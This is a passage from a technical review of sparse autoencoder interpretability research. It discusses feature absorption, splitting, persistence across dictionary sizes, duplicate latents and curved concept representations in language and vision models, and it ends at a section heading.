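Chanin and colleagues checked whether the "short" latent had taken over the information about the first letter. Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually was, so it contributed a similar amount along the S direction. Zeroing it affected the model's spelling answer far more than zeroing any other latent. The effect disappeared when they removed the S component from the latent's direction before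 zeroing the latent.

Looking only at examples that activate the "starts with S" latent would not reveal the gap. Comparing decoder directions might not reveal it either, because absorption can change which inputs activate the general latent without changing its direction.

### Why a sparsity objective rewards absorption

Let $\mathbf{w}_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $\mathbf{w}_2$ the direction for "short". Suppose that they are perpendicular, have length 1 and always occur at strength 1. Every input with "short" also has "starts with S", so its activation vector is $\mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of SAEs with these decoder directions, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption):

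$$\mathbf{d}_1 = \mathbf{w}_1, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \mathbf{w}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{w}_1$$

On the word "short", the encoder gives the first latent an activation of $1-\delta$ and the second an activation of 1. The reconstruction is then

$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{w}_1 + (\mathbf{w}_2 + \delta\,\mathbf{w}_1) = \mathbf{w}_1 + \mathbf{w}_2$$

which is exact for every value of $\delta$. Other words that start with S activate only the first latent, at strength 1, and their reconstruction is exact as well. The reconstruction error therefore gives training no reason to prefer one value of $\delta$ over another. The L1 penalty does. If a share $p$ of inputs contain "short" and a share $q$ contain some other word that starts with S, the average penalty is

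$$p\,(2-\delta) + q$$

This is lowest at $\delta = 1$, where the "starts with S" latent is completely inactive on "short".

The proof lets $\mathbf{d}_2$ grow longer without penalty, whereas many SAEs fix the length of every decoder direction at 1. Absorption still lowers the penalty on "short" under that restriction, just as a single "blue square" latent incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "blue" and "square". A limit on the number of active latents also favours complete absorption, because "short" then needs one latent instead of two.

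Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training SAEs on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present. The other two features were unaffected.

Absorption was partial when the parent's strength varied. A combined latent could not represent every ratio of parent to child, so the parent's latent stayed weakly active as a correction. Its activation was 0.22 when both features had strength 1 and fell to 0 when the parent's strength was 0.75. Milder absorption also occurred when the child appeared without the parent 5 percent of the time.

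Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. In dictionaries with a low L0 (few active latents), first-letter latents were usually right when active but missed many words. In those with a high L0, they missed fewer words but were active on more wrong ones.

Their measure probably underestimates absorption. It counts a case only if all the main latents for a letter are inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest. It also relies on setting latents to zero, which stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B because the model has by then moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025) uses a revised version that compares latents with the probe's direction instead, so it also works in later layers.

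### Inserting latents from a larger dictionary

Splitting and absorption rearrange information that a smaller dictionary already contains, but a larger dictionary may also contain information that the smaller one lacks. To distinguish these cases, Leask and colleagues used SAE stitching, the insertion test that supports the matching threshold of 0.7. They count a latent from the larger dictionary as overlapping if it has a close match in the smaller one, and as novel if it doesn't.

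Leask and colleagues compared two GPT-2 dictionaries and found that 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close match among the 768 in the smaller one. Adding all the unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its error by almost 10 percent. One unmatched latent responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had cosine similarities of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, twice the increase in the larger dictionary. In a comparison of dictionaries of equal size, 94 percent of latents had a match, so ordinary variation between training runs is unlikely to explain most of the 657.

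Overlapping latents have to replace existing ones rather than be added alongside them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above the threshold and swapped each linked group as a whole. They added the novel latents first and then made the swaps, moving step by step from 768 latents to 12,288. The swaps almost always reduced the number of active latents. Their effect on the error is less clear, because the researchers report an average improvement in the main text but a general increase in error in an appendix figure caption.

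Some groups showed ordinary splitting, with one latent replaced by two narrower ones. In others, a latent in the larger dictionary was close to several latents in the smaller one, which suggested that it combined them.

### Taking latents apart

Leask and colleagues tested this suggestion with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. They trained it to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions in a large GPT-2 dictionary from about four of its 2,304 units, which they call meta-latents.

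One original latent responded to Albert Einstein. The descriptions of its meta-latents covered scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system broke down into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

To test such decompositions, they gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description out of five. It chose correctly for 73 percent of 1,000 latents, while random guessing would get 20 percent. The test is fairly easy because the other four descriptions came from random latents. For example, the meta-latent descriptions "Scientists" and "Germany" are enough to choose Einstein over a latent for punctuation, even if they leave out most of what is specific to Einstein.

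The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the decoder directions. This is well above chance, since four directions chosen from 2,304 random ones would typically capture less than a tenth of a random vector in 768 dimensions. But a rebuilt direction therefore has a cosine of only roughly 0.74 with the original, just above the usual threshold for a match.

The other 45 percent could be a failure of the meta-SAE. With more units, or more than four per latent, it might have rebuilt the directions fully, which would mean the latents are combinations of simpler parts. Alternatively, each latent may have a component of its own. The network could have a single, indivisible Einstein feature whose direction is similar to those for scientists and Germany. A meta-SAE would find the same related concepts in that case, but the feature would only resemble them, not be made of them.

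Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with its closest counterpart from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE worked almost as well. So large dictionaries reuse directions that small ones contain. This result does not cover the part that the meta-SAE leaves unexplained, which is where an indivisible Einstein feature would be.

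### Latents that persist as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from experiments that followed their theorems about recovering common features. They studied two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model converts a whole text into one vector, mainly so that software can find texts with similar meanings. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million of these vectors.

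A latent counts as persistent if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6 percent of directions persisted for Gemini and 69.4 percent for Nemotron. Comparing activations instead of directions gave 59.7 percent for Gemini and 66.4 percent for Nemotron.

They also trained some dictionaries from a second seed and some with $k$ raised to 128, leaving the larger dictionaries unchanged. These are the results for Gemini:

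| Latents | Original $k$ | Match in another seed | Persistent, original $k$ | Persistent, $k=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 32 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 58.7% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 39.3% |

With 32,768 latents, the share that persist when the dictionary grows is close to the share that reappear when only the seed changes. Much of the apparent loss from growing such a dictionary may therefore be ordinary variation between runs. With 512 latents, the two shares differ much more, so size itself has more effect.

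Raising $k$ lowered persistence in all three Gemini dictionaries and in the two smaller Nemotron dictionaries. In the largest Nemotron dictionary, with 32,768 latents, persistence rose slightly, from 38.9 to 41.5 percent.

Persistent latents tended to be more frequent, as the theorems predict. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more frequent than a randomly chosen non-persistent one at least 80 percent of the time. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller dictionaries, but many more narrow latents. In ordinary clustering, by contrast, all the clusters shrink as their number grows.

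### Parent features that vanish and return

If large dictionaries keep their broad latents, absorption should eventually reverse. Peng and colleagues tested this on first letters, as well as on the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each category, such as words that start with "a", they selected the single latent that best identified it. They then measured how often that latent was active on new words with various two-letter beginnings:

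| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the "a" latent had large gaps, and separate latents covered "ab", "ap" and "as". The dictionary with 131,072 latents had both a general "a" latent without these gaps and narrower latents for the two-letter beginnings. Average recovery across all the categories at each level of the three hierarchies was also best at one of the two largest sizes.

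They explain the pattern with a small example in which the features are "pet", "cat" and "dog", and every pet is either a cat or a dog. If the dictionary has only one latent for these features, the best choice is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and it is active on all pets. With two latents, the best choice is "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". These reconstruct each input exactly with one active latent, but neither is active on all pets. With three latents, the dictionary can represent "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, but each input then needs two active latents.

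The last step depends on having enough active latents as well as enough latents overall. In the main experiment, $k$, the number of active latents, was 32 for dictionaries with up to 4,096 latents, 64 for those with up to 32,768, and 128 for the two largest. Both dictionary size and $k$ therefore increased over the range where the parent features returned. When Peng and colleagues gave small dictionaries the same $k$ as the largest ones, the decline disappeared, and they suggest that too low a $k$ may be the main cause of splitting.

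That control covered only five of the nine sizes and left out 2,048, the size at which they had documented the fragmented "a" latent. The results show that parent features can coexist with their children in a large dictionary, but they don't show whether the dictionary's size or its higher $k$ makes this possible.

### How far the results conflict

The two groups disagree partly because they ask different questions. Leask and colleagues ask how many latents in the larger dictionary are new or divisible, while Peng and colleagues ask how many latents in the smaller one persist in the larger. Both results can hold for the same pair of dictionaries. For example, the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary has 2,974 persistent directions, which would make up 2.3 percent of a dictionary with 131,072 latents. The remaining 97.7 percent could be new features, combinations or a mixture of both.

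The GPT-2 results are also consistent with persistence. In the larger dictionary, 879 latents closely matched a latent in the smaller one, so all 768 of the smaller dictionary's latents could have persisted. Because 879 is more than 768, some of the smaller dictionary's latents must have had more than one match, as splitting would produce.

Both groups used a threshold of 0.7 for these comparisons, and a latent can pass it despite substantial changes. In the 2,048-latent dictionary of Peng and colleagues, the fragmented "a" latent has a cosine of about 0.92 with the complete "a" latent in the largest dictionary. The "ap" latent mixes in part of the "a" direction, but its cosine with the purer "ap" latent is still about 0.84. Both pairs would count as matches, even though the two "a" latents differ in when they are active and the two "ap" latents differ in what they combine. Finding a similar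 direction in another dictionary is therefore weak evidence that a latent is indivisible.

Sparsity is a more substantial difference. The GPT-2 dictionaries were trained with an L1 penalty, and their average number of active latents stayed near 43 as dictionary size grew from 3,072 to 98,304 latents. Peng and colleagues used TopK and raised $k$ from 32 to 128. If larger dictionaries need more active latents to represent parents and children separately, the GPT-2 dictionaries were unlikely to do so. The L1 penalty would have discouraged this separation in any case.

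The studies also used different models. Leask and colleagues used activations from the middle of GPT-2 and Gemma 2, where each vector belongs to one token and later layers process it further. Peng and colleagues used text embeddings. An embedding is the final output for a whole text, and the model is trained to place related texts close together. Features in embeddings may be easier to separate, or they may be different in kind. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

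The two groups also use opposite ends of the size range as their reference. Leask and colleagues break latents from a large dictionary into 2,304 simpler units. Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their largest dictionary as approximate atoms and break latents from smaller dictionaries into them. For example, one latent in their 4,096-latent dictionary responded to various uses of "transform". They rebuilt its direction from 17 latents of the largest dictionary, with a cosine similarity of 0.975 to the original. The main components covered the word itself, the Transformers franchise, electrical transformers, change in general and geometric transformations.

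Decomposition works in both directions, so it cannot by itself identify the basic units. The "transform" example is more convincing than the Einstein one because the reconstruction is much closer and the parts are separate meanings that a small dictionary had plausibly merged. But it is a single selected latent, and the larger dictionary has 57 times as many units to choose from.

The two studies agree that small dictionaries are incomplete and that many of their latents closely resemble latents in larger ones. They disagree about whether enlarging a dictionary eventually produces latents that cannot be divided further. An experiment on one language model that varied dictionary size and the number of active latents separately would test this more directly than either study does.

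### Keeping broad and narrow latents together

Matryoshka SAEs try to prevent absorption by changing the training objective. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B that had to reconstruct each activation vector five times, using the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all of the latents. The main part of the loss adds up the five errors:

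$$L = \sum_{m} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_m\|_2^2$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents.

Suppose "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" comes later. If the "short" latent absorbs the S component, the full reconstruction can still be perfect. But the first reconstruction cannot use the "short" latent, so it will lack the S component on that word. The "starts with S" latent has to stay active to prevent this error.

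On the first-letter test, with an average of 40 active latents, the absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. Matryoshka SAEs needed an average of one latent per letter, while BatchTopK SAEs needed three. Matryoshka SAEs explained slightly less variance (70 percent, compared with 72 percent) and took about 50 percent longer to train.

Bussmann and colleagues saw the same difference in a small model trained on children's stories. In an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the dictionary had separate latents for Lily and Sue, and the general latent stopped firing on those names. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had the specific latents and also a general one that still fired on the names. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs were also better at isolating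 single concepts, and most of their scores held steady or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 latents to 65,000, while those of other designs often declined.

The objective protects a general latent only from absorption by latents in later groups. Any two latents among the first 2,048 are always included together, so one can still absorb part of the other. The absorption scores also come only from a spelling task, which later work on hierarchical designs, such as *Tree SAE* (2026), still uses.

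Nesting also does not make a dictionary unique, even when it preserves broad latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that it does not ensure that the same latents recur across training runs or sparsity levels. In Song and colleagues' retraining experiments, Matryoshka SAEs agreed less across seeds than TopK SAEs did.

### Different training data

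Changing the training text can also change a dictionary. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on a collection of 13 text datasets and on four subsets of six datasets each. They made two of the subsets by splitting 12 of the datasets according to whether they drew on Wikipedia, and the other two by splitting the same 12 at random.

Between 26 and 59 percent of latents had a one-to-one match in a dictionary trained on another collection. As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15 percent of those directions matched, and the median was 1 percent.

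The baseline shows that similar data do not automatically produce matching directions. It is a weak comparison, though, because principal components can rotate freely when the data vary by similar amounts along several of them. Also, eight of the ten pairs of collections share some texts, all except the two pairs made up of opposite halves of the same division.

Matches between dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds provide a baseline. For Gemini, 87 percent of latents matched across seeds in dictionaries of 4,096 latents and 54.5 percent in dictionaries of 32,768, so the figure for 16,384 probably lies in between. If so, the lower end of the range across collections reflects a real effect of the text, while the upper end is close to what retraining on the same data would give.

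Frequency again predicted which latents would match. Across the separate halves, latents common in both collections were much more likely to have a counterpart than latents rare in at least one. This would be expected if each dictionary mainly learns the features that are common in its own training text. A missing latent is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. For example, a dictionary trained without medical text may have no latent for a disease that the model represents well.

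### Different language models

Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries for two embedding models by running about 89 million texts through both models and correlating the activations of the dictionaries' latents. Comparing decoder directions does not work across different models, because their activation spaces have unrelated axes and often different numbers of dimensions.

A search for one-to-one matches between the two dictionaries of 131,072 latents found about 11,000 with a correlation of at least 0.7, or 8 percent of each dictionary, and about 27,000 with a correlation of at least 0.5, or 21 percent. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the search considered only a shortlist of candidates for each latent. Larger dictionaries had more matches, but these generally made up a smaller share of each dictionary.

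Some matches are between latents for specific subjects, such as comments in source code (correlation 0.67) and trade tariffs (0.65). On texts about tariffs, the two matched latents often differed in strength, and sometimes only one was active, so even the clearer matches are similar rather than identical.

The agreement is also lower than between dictionaries for a single model. When Peng and colleagues compared activations across training collections, 22 to 61 percent of latents matched at the 0.7 threshold, although those dictionaries were only an eighth of the size. Some of the agreement between models may come from the texts, because any two systems that recognise a distinctive topic will respond to the same passages. The matches show that both models distinguish many of the same topics, but not that they build their representations of those topics from the same basic units. Models that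 generate text may agree more or less than these do, because they have to represent what comes next as well as what a passage is about.

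## Several latents for one concept

When a single dictionary contains several latents for one concept, some may be duplicates, which can distort comparisons between dictionaries. Others cover neighbouring parts of a concept that varies continuously, such as temperature or the day of the week, and the dictionary may need all of them.

### Detecting duplicates

The usual test computes the cosine similarity between decoder directions within one dictionary and counts the pairs at or above 0.7. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, make non-redundancy one of five criteria for a good dictionary. They explain that the test uses decoders because the decoder direction is what a latent contributes, while the encoder weights determine when it is active. They checked the test against written descriptions of the latents in about 95,000 pairs from 136 SAEs. Descriptions became more similar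 as the cosine rose, with a rank correlation of 0.42, and the trend was positive in 130 of the SAEs.

A pair that only just passes the threshold is not interchangeable. Suppose a researcher replaces two latents of cosine $c$ with one latent halfway between them. On an input that activated only one of the two, the new latent misses a share

$$\frac{1-c}{2}$$

of the squared length of the old contribution. That is 0.5 percent at a cosine of 0.99, but 15 percent at 0.7.

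Counting pairs also exaggerates large groups, since ten copies of one direction make 45 pairs. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts latents into groups in which every pair passes the threshold. This prevents a chain of similar latents from forming one large group when its two ends are quite different.

A second test is co-activation, or how often two latents are active on the same token. Zhang and Wang found that in 21.5 percent of pairs with similar decoders, the two latents were active at mostly separate positions. In another 15.3 percent, one latent was active mostly at positions where the other was also active, as can happen with feature absorption.

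They call the first pattern feature sharding when the two encoders also differ. In a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Pythia-160M, one latent was active on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". In a sample of text, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. The cosine similarity was 0.74 between their decoder directions and 0.21 between their encoder directions.

Zhang and Wang then added each decoder direction to the model's activations at positions where neither latent was active. Both additions raised the model's score for the same next word, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61), even though the two latents respond to different words. The test covered only 18 similar prompts.

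### Why training leaves duplicates in place

As in the "blue square" example, a sparsity objective favours one combined latent over two that are always active together in the same proportions. Zhang and Wang point out that this objective does not directly penalise similar decoder directions. If two latents share a direction but are active on different inputs, merging them does not reduce the sparsity penalty, because each input already activates only one of them. Sharding also keeps latents from going dead, so a loss term that penalises dead latents may encourage it.

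Exact copies are an exception to the first point. If decoder directions have length 1, an activation of 1 in one latent adds 1 to the L1 penalty, and activations of 0.6 and 0.4 in two identical latents also add 1. An L1 penalty therefore does not discourage copies that are active together, but in a TopK SAE they would take up two of the $k$ places.

This may be why Choi and colleagues found more duplicates in ReLU SAEs than in TopK ones. It does not explain why they also found many in SAEs that use matching pursuit. Once matching pursuit has selected one copy and subtracted its contribution, nothing remains along that direction for a second copy to reconstruct, so those copies must mostly be active on different inputs.

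The design of the SAE can also produce duplicates. Some SAEs save computation by splitting the dictionary into smaller "expert" dictionaries and sending each input to only one. *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that the experts often learned the same features. A single active expert has to reconstruct the whole vector, so a feature that occurs with many kinds of input needs a latent in several experts. The paper's alternative uses at least two experts for each input and amplifies the differences between latents within each expert. It reduced redundancy by 99 percent compared with earlier SAEs of this kind.

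### Duplicates among dominant latents

Duplicates matter more if they involve the latents that contribute most to the dictionary's account of an input. Zhang and Wang measure this contribution with dominance, a latent's share of the total activation on input $x$:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

If three latents are active at strengths 6, 3 and 1, their dominance is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A latent's mean dominance is its average dominance over inputs, which is high if the latent is active often, strongly or both. Activation is very uneven. In dictionaries of about 4,000 to 130,000 latents, the ten most frequently active latents accounted for a median of 7.8 percent of the activation on an input, and for more than 30 percent in some dictionaries.

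They ranked the latents in each of more than 600 SAEs by mean dominance and split them into quarters. The SAEs were of seven designs, and most were trained on language models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. In the median SAE, latents in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many similar partners as the average active latent, at the cosine threshold of 0.7. The ratio was above 1 in 71.5 percent of SAEs. Because the ratio compares latents within the same dictionary, it does not measure how common duplicates are overall.

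The duplicates are also unevenly spread across dictionaries. In ReLU SAEs, on average, 26.1 percent of the ten most dominant latents (fewer than three) had a similar partner in the top quarter, and there were 4.7 similar pairs within the ten. Three latents can form at most three pairs, so some dictionaries must have much larger groups of similar latents among their top ten, while others have few or none.

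To measure interpretability, Zhang and Wang had a language model describe each latent from its strongest examples. The model then used the description to rank three new passages by how strongly they activated the latent. Random guessing would rank all three correctly 17 percent of the time. The score was 61.8 percent for the top quarter and 64.1 percent for the rest.

A gap of 2.3 points is small, and 35 percent of SAEs did not show it. It was larger for BatchTopK, where scores rose from 61.5 percent in the most dominant quarter to 69.9 percent in the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had no significant gap, possibly because the ones tested had many active latents per input. The descriptions were limited to 15 words, which might put broad latents at a disadvantage, but the average gap persisted with longer descriptions. It also persisted among latents with similar activation frequencies.

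Duplicates also complicate experiments that delete a latent to test whether a behaviour depends on the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that if the behaviour persists, a second latent may still represent the concept, and recommends reporting the duplication rate alongside the reconstruction error.

### How duplicates inflate consistency

Choi and colleagues wanted dictionaries to agree more across seeds. They replaced the SAE encoder with an iterative search for the best sparse code for each input. After the search chooses the active latents, a second step recomputes their strengths without the sparsity penalty, which would otherwise make them too small. A separate penalty pushes apart the decoder directions of similar latents that are active on the same input.

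To find out what each part contributed, they trained versions with 12,288 latents on CLIP ViT-B/16, a vision model, and on Pythia-160M. Without the similarity penalty, the dictionaries contained thousands of duplicates. Keeping only one latent from each group at a threshold of 0.6 removed 41 percent of the latents for CLIP and 29 percent for Pythia. It also lowered the average cosine after one-to-one matching between seeds:

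| Version | CLIP ViT-B/16 | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| No similarity penalty, all latents | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| No similarity penalty, duplicates removed | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.78 | 0.81 |

With all latents included, the similarity penalty appears to make the dictionaries less consistent. When the duplicates are removed, this apparent drop in consistency disappears for CLIP and becomes an increase for Pythia.

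The percentages depend on a lenient threshold. At a cosine of 0.6, merging two latents can lose 20 percent of the squared length, so some of the removed latents were probably related rather than redundant. Higher thresholds removed fewer latents and lowered the consistency score less. The figures also come from a version of the researchers' own method with one part switched off, so they do not imply that 41 percent of the latents in an ordinary SAE are duplicates.

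Duplicate latents inflate the average matched cosine between runs when the runs duplicate the same concept. Suppose each of two runs has three copies of a "blue" latent and one other latent, and the two other latents have a cosine of 0.2. The average matched cosine is $(1+1+1+0.2)/4 = 0.8$. With one copy of "blue" in each run, it is $(1+0.2)/2 = 0.6$. The runs have learned the same concepts in both cases, but the first average counts the match on "blue" three times.

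Copies can also lower agreement, as in the synthetic example where one run had spare copies of "blue" and the other had spare copies of "square". In real dictionaries, copies may be more likely to inflate the score, because frequent latents reappear most reliably across seeds, and Zhang and Wang's results suggest that the most dominant latents, many of them frequent, have the most near-copies.

Choi and colleagues also compared their full method with ordinary SAEs on two vision models and two language models. This table gives averages over dictionary sizes and sparsity levels for most of the designs. A latent is usable if it is neither dead nor duplicated.

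| Design | Cosine of matched directions | Correlation of matched activations | Usable latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 94% |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 99% |
| BatchTopK | 0.68 | 0.65 | 100% |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 100% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.82 | 0.49 | 76% |
| Choi and colleagues' method | 0.84 | 0.78 | 100% |

Matching pursuit has the second-highest agreement in directions between runs, but nearly a quarter of its latents are unusable and its activations agree poorly. Duplicate latents could produce this combination. If a dictionary has several copies of a direction, one-to-one matching easily finds a copy in the other run, but the two copies may be active on different inputs. Comparing activations as well as directions therefore helps expose inflated agreement.

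ReLU SAEs have more duplicate latents than TopK SAEs, which could explain part of their greater stability in some of the retraining studies. However, only 6 percent of the ReLU SAEs' latents are unusable here, probably too few to account for the large differences in those studies.

### Covering a circle with latents

A dictionary can also have several latents for one concept because a single direction cannot represent the concept. The standard example is the days of the week, which lie on a circle.

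Many sets of latents can cover such a circle equally well. SAE activations are never negative, so two latents can reproduce only the wedge between their directions. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reproduce every point on a circle centred on the origin, with at most two active at a time. Seven evenly spaced latents can too, and either set still reconstructs the circle exactly when rotated by any angle. Reconstruction error and a limit of two active latents therefore don't distinguish between these sets.

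An L1 penalty can break the tie, because it is lowest when each input has a latent pointing in its direction. If the activations form seven tight clusters, one per day, the penalty is lowest with one latent pointing at each cluster. But if they are spread evenly around the circle, rotating all the latents together does not change the average penalty.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that such equivalent coverings help explain why retrained SAEs disagree. They use "manifold" for any curve or curved surface on which a network's representations of a concept seem to lie. The explanation is limited for a single circle because four or more evenly spaced latents give every direction in the circle's plane a match at 0.7, as with the shared plane in the synthetic data. Coverings can more easily fail to match on surfaces that extend into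 more dimensions. Such surfaces might help explain why unstable latents occupy a similar region in every run although few reappear individually.

### Curved concepts in synthetic data and a language model

Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways for a dictionary to represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and the same group handles every point.
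- In shattering, different latents cover different regions, with little overlap.
- In dilution, many latents overlap across the manifold, and no small group accounts for all of it.

They first tested TopK SAEs on synthetic data. They built 48 shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and placed each in its own randomly oriented subspace of a 128-dimensional space. They made each sample by adding points from four of the shapes. The dictionaries had 512 latents, and $k$ ranged from 3 to 25. As $k$ increased, the dictionaries went from shattering to capture to dilution.

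Capture was best near $k = 4$, which is surprising because the shapes occupy an average of 2.6 dimensions each, so fixed groups for four of them would normally need about ten active latents. In a separate analysis of which latents were active together, the groups matched the shapes most clearly at $k$ between about 8 and 16, closer to the expected ten.

For a real model, the researchers used activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that varied one concept at a time. The 420 sentences about days also varied the time of day. Principal component analysis showed the days as a circle, the years as a helix and the colours as a bowl-shaped surface. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

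Bhalla and colleagues then trained SAEs of five designs, most with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and kept those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each concept, they added latents one at a time, starting with the most useful, and measured how well the selected latents reconstructed the shape. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupied. Since activations cannot be negative, a circle may need three latents instead of two, but this small difference does not explain the result. They conclude that current SAEs dilute these concepts.

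Each latent covered a limited region. On the circle of days, different latents dominated near different days, and the boundaries between their regions depended on the SAE design. Among the latents for years, some responded to the last digit, so they were active for one year in every ten, while others responded to the decade.

Decoder directions from different SAEs agreed poorly, but the SAEs' activations agreed well on inputs from a single manifold. Bhalla and colleagues infer that different SAEs preserve the manifold's shape even when their latents differ. As with replacement tests on whole dictionaries, this agreement is weak evidence, because accurate reconstruction alone would preserve the shape.

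### A circle from separate features

A principal component plot can show a circle even when the network has no circular feature. For example, a network might have seven one-dimensional features, one for each day of the week, where the directions for neighbouring days have a cosine of 0.5 and all other pairs are perpendicular. These directions span seven dimensions. But after subtracting their average, the first two principal components contain 65 percent of the variance, and the days lie in order on a perfect circle when plotted on them. The days form a circle whenever the similarity between two days depends only on how far apart they are in the weekly cycle and falls as that distance grows.

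If the network works this way, a dictionary with seven latents for the days of the week has the right features and has not split a single feature into pieces. Training text could produce such similarities, because people write about neighbouring days in similar ways. Bhalla and colleagues note that curved representations reflect regularities in the data, which is consistent with either account.

Their intervention does not settle the question either. Reducing a "Wednesday" feature while increasing a "Thursday" feature would also change the predictions smoothly. The latents for last digits and decades suggest that at least some curves could consist of separate parts. A stronger test would keep only the two-dimensional part of the day representation and check whether the model still handles days correctly. In the seven-feature example, this would discard 35 percent of the variance, which the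 model may need. Bhalla and colleagues do not claim that networks strictly follow their model, and they leave open whether "manifold" is the right word.

### Telling duplicates from neighbouring pieces

Decoder similarity alone can fail to distinguish the two. Seven latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of 0.62 with their neighbours and −0.90 with the latents almost opposite. At a threshold of 0.6, the grouping procedure of Choi and colleagues would pair neighbours and delete three of the seven, although merging a pair loses 19 percent of the squared length. A threshold of 0.9 would keep all seven, but the procedure could still group latents spaced more closely around the same circle.

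A researcher who knows the concept can vary it step by step and plot each latent's activation. Neighbouring pieces peak at successive values, such as Monday and then Tuesday, and overlap in between. Duplicates show no such order. They either respond to the same values or, if they are shards, divide the inputs by something unrelated to the concept, such as the surrounding grammar. Merging provides a second check:

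| Relationship | Decoder directions | Activations | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicates | Nearly identical | Same values of the concept | Almost none |
| Shards | Nearly identical | Same values, different contexts | Loses the distinction between contexts |
| Neighbouring pieces | Change gradually along the curve | Successive values, with overlap | Loses position on the curve |

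Some similar latents fit none of these rows. Choi and colleagues found a ReLU latent in CLIP that responded generally to beer-related objects. Five latents from their own dictionary each had a cosine above 0.7 with it, but they responded to different details, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Their cosines with one another were only about 0.5, as expected if each combined a shared "beer" direction with a part of its own, since $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$. They resemble the narrower latents that feature splitting produces, and merging them would lose the details.

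When the concept is unknown, researchers have to find the group of latents before they can study it. Bhalla and colleagues do this with an Ising model, a statistical model of which latents are active together:

$$p(\mathbf{s}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it is not, and $h_i$ accounts for how often it is active. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two latents after allowing for all the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Strong couplings of either sign can therefore reveal a group, even when its latents cover different parts of a curve and are seldom active together.

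In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperature, these couplings clearly separated the concepts. So did the probability that one latent is active when another is, but decoder cosine and the correlation between activation strengths did not. When applied to a whole dictionary, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and one the researchers had not looked for, which tracked the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. The researchers consider the method unreliable because latents that respond to several concepts blur the groups, and because the couplings alone cannot distinguish pieces of a curve from separate features that exclude one another.

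## Controls and tests of what latents do in the network

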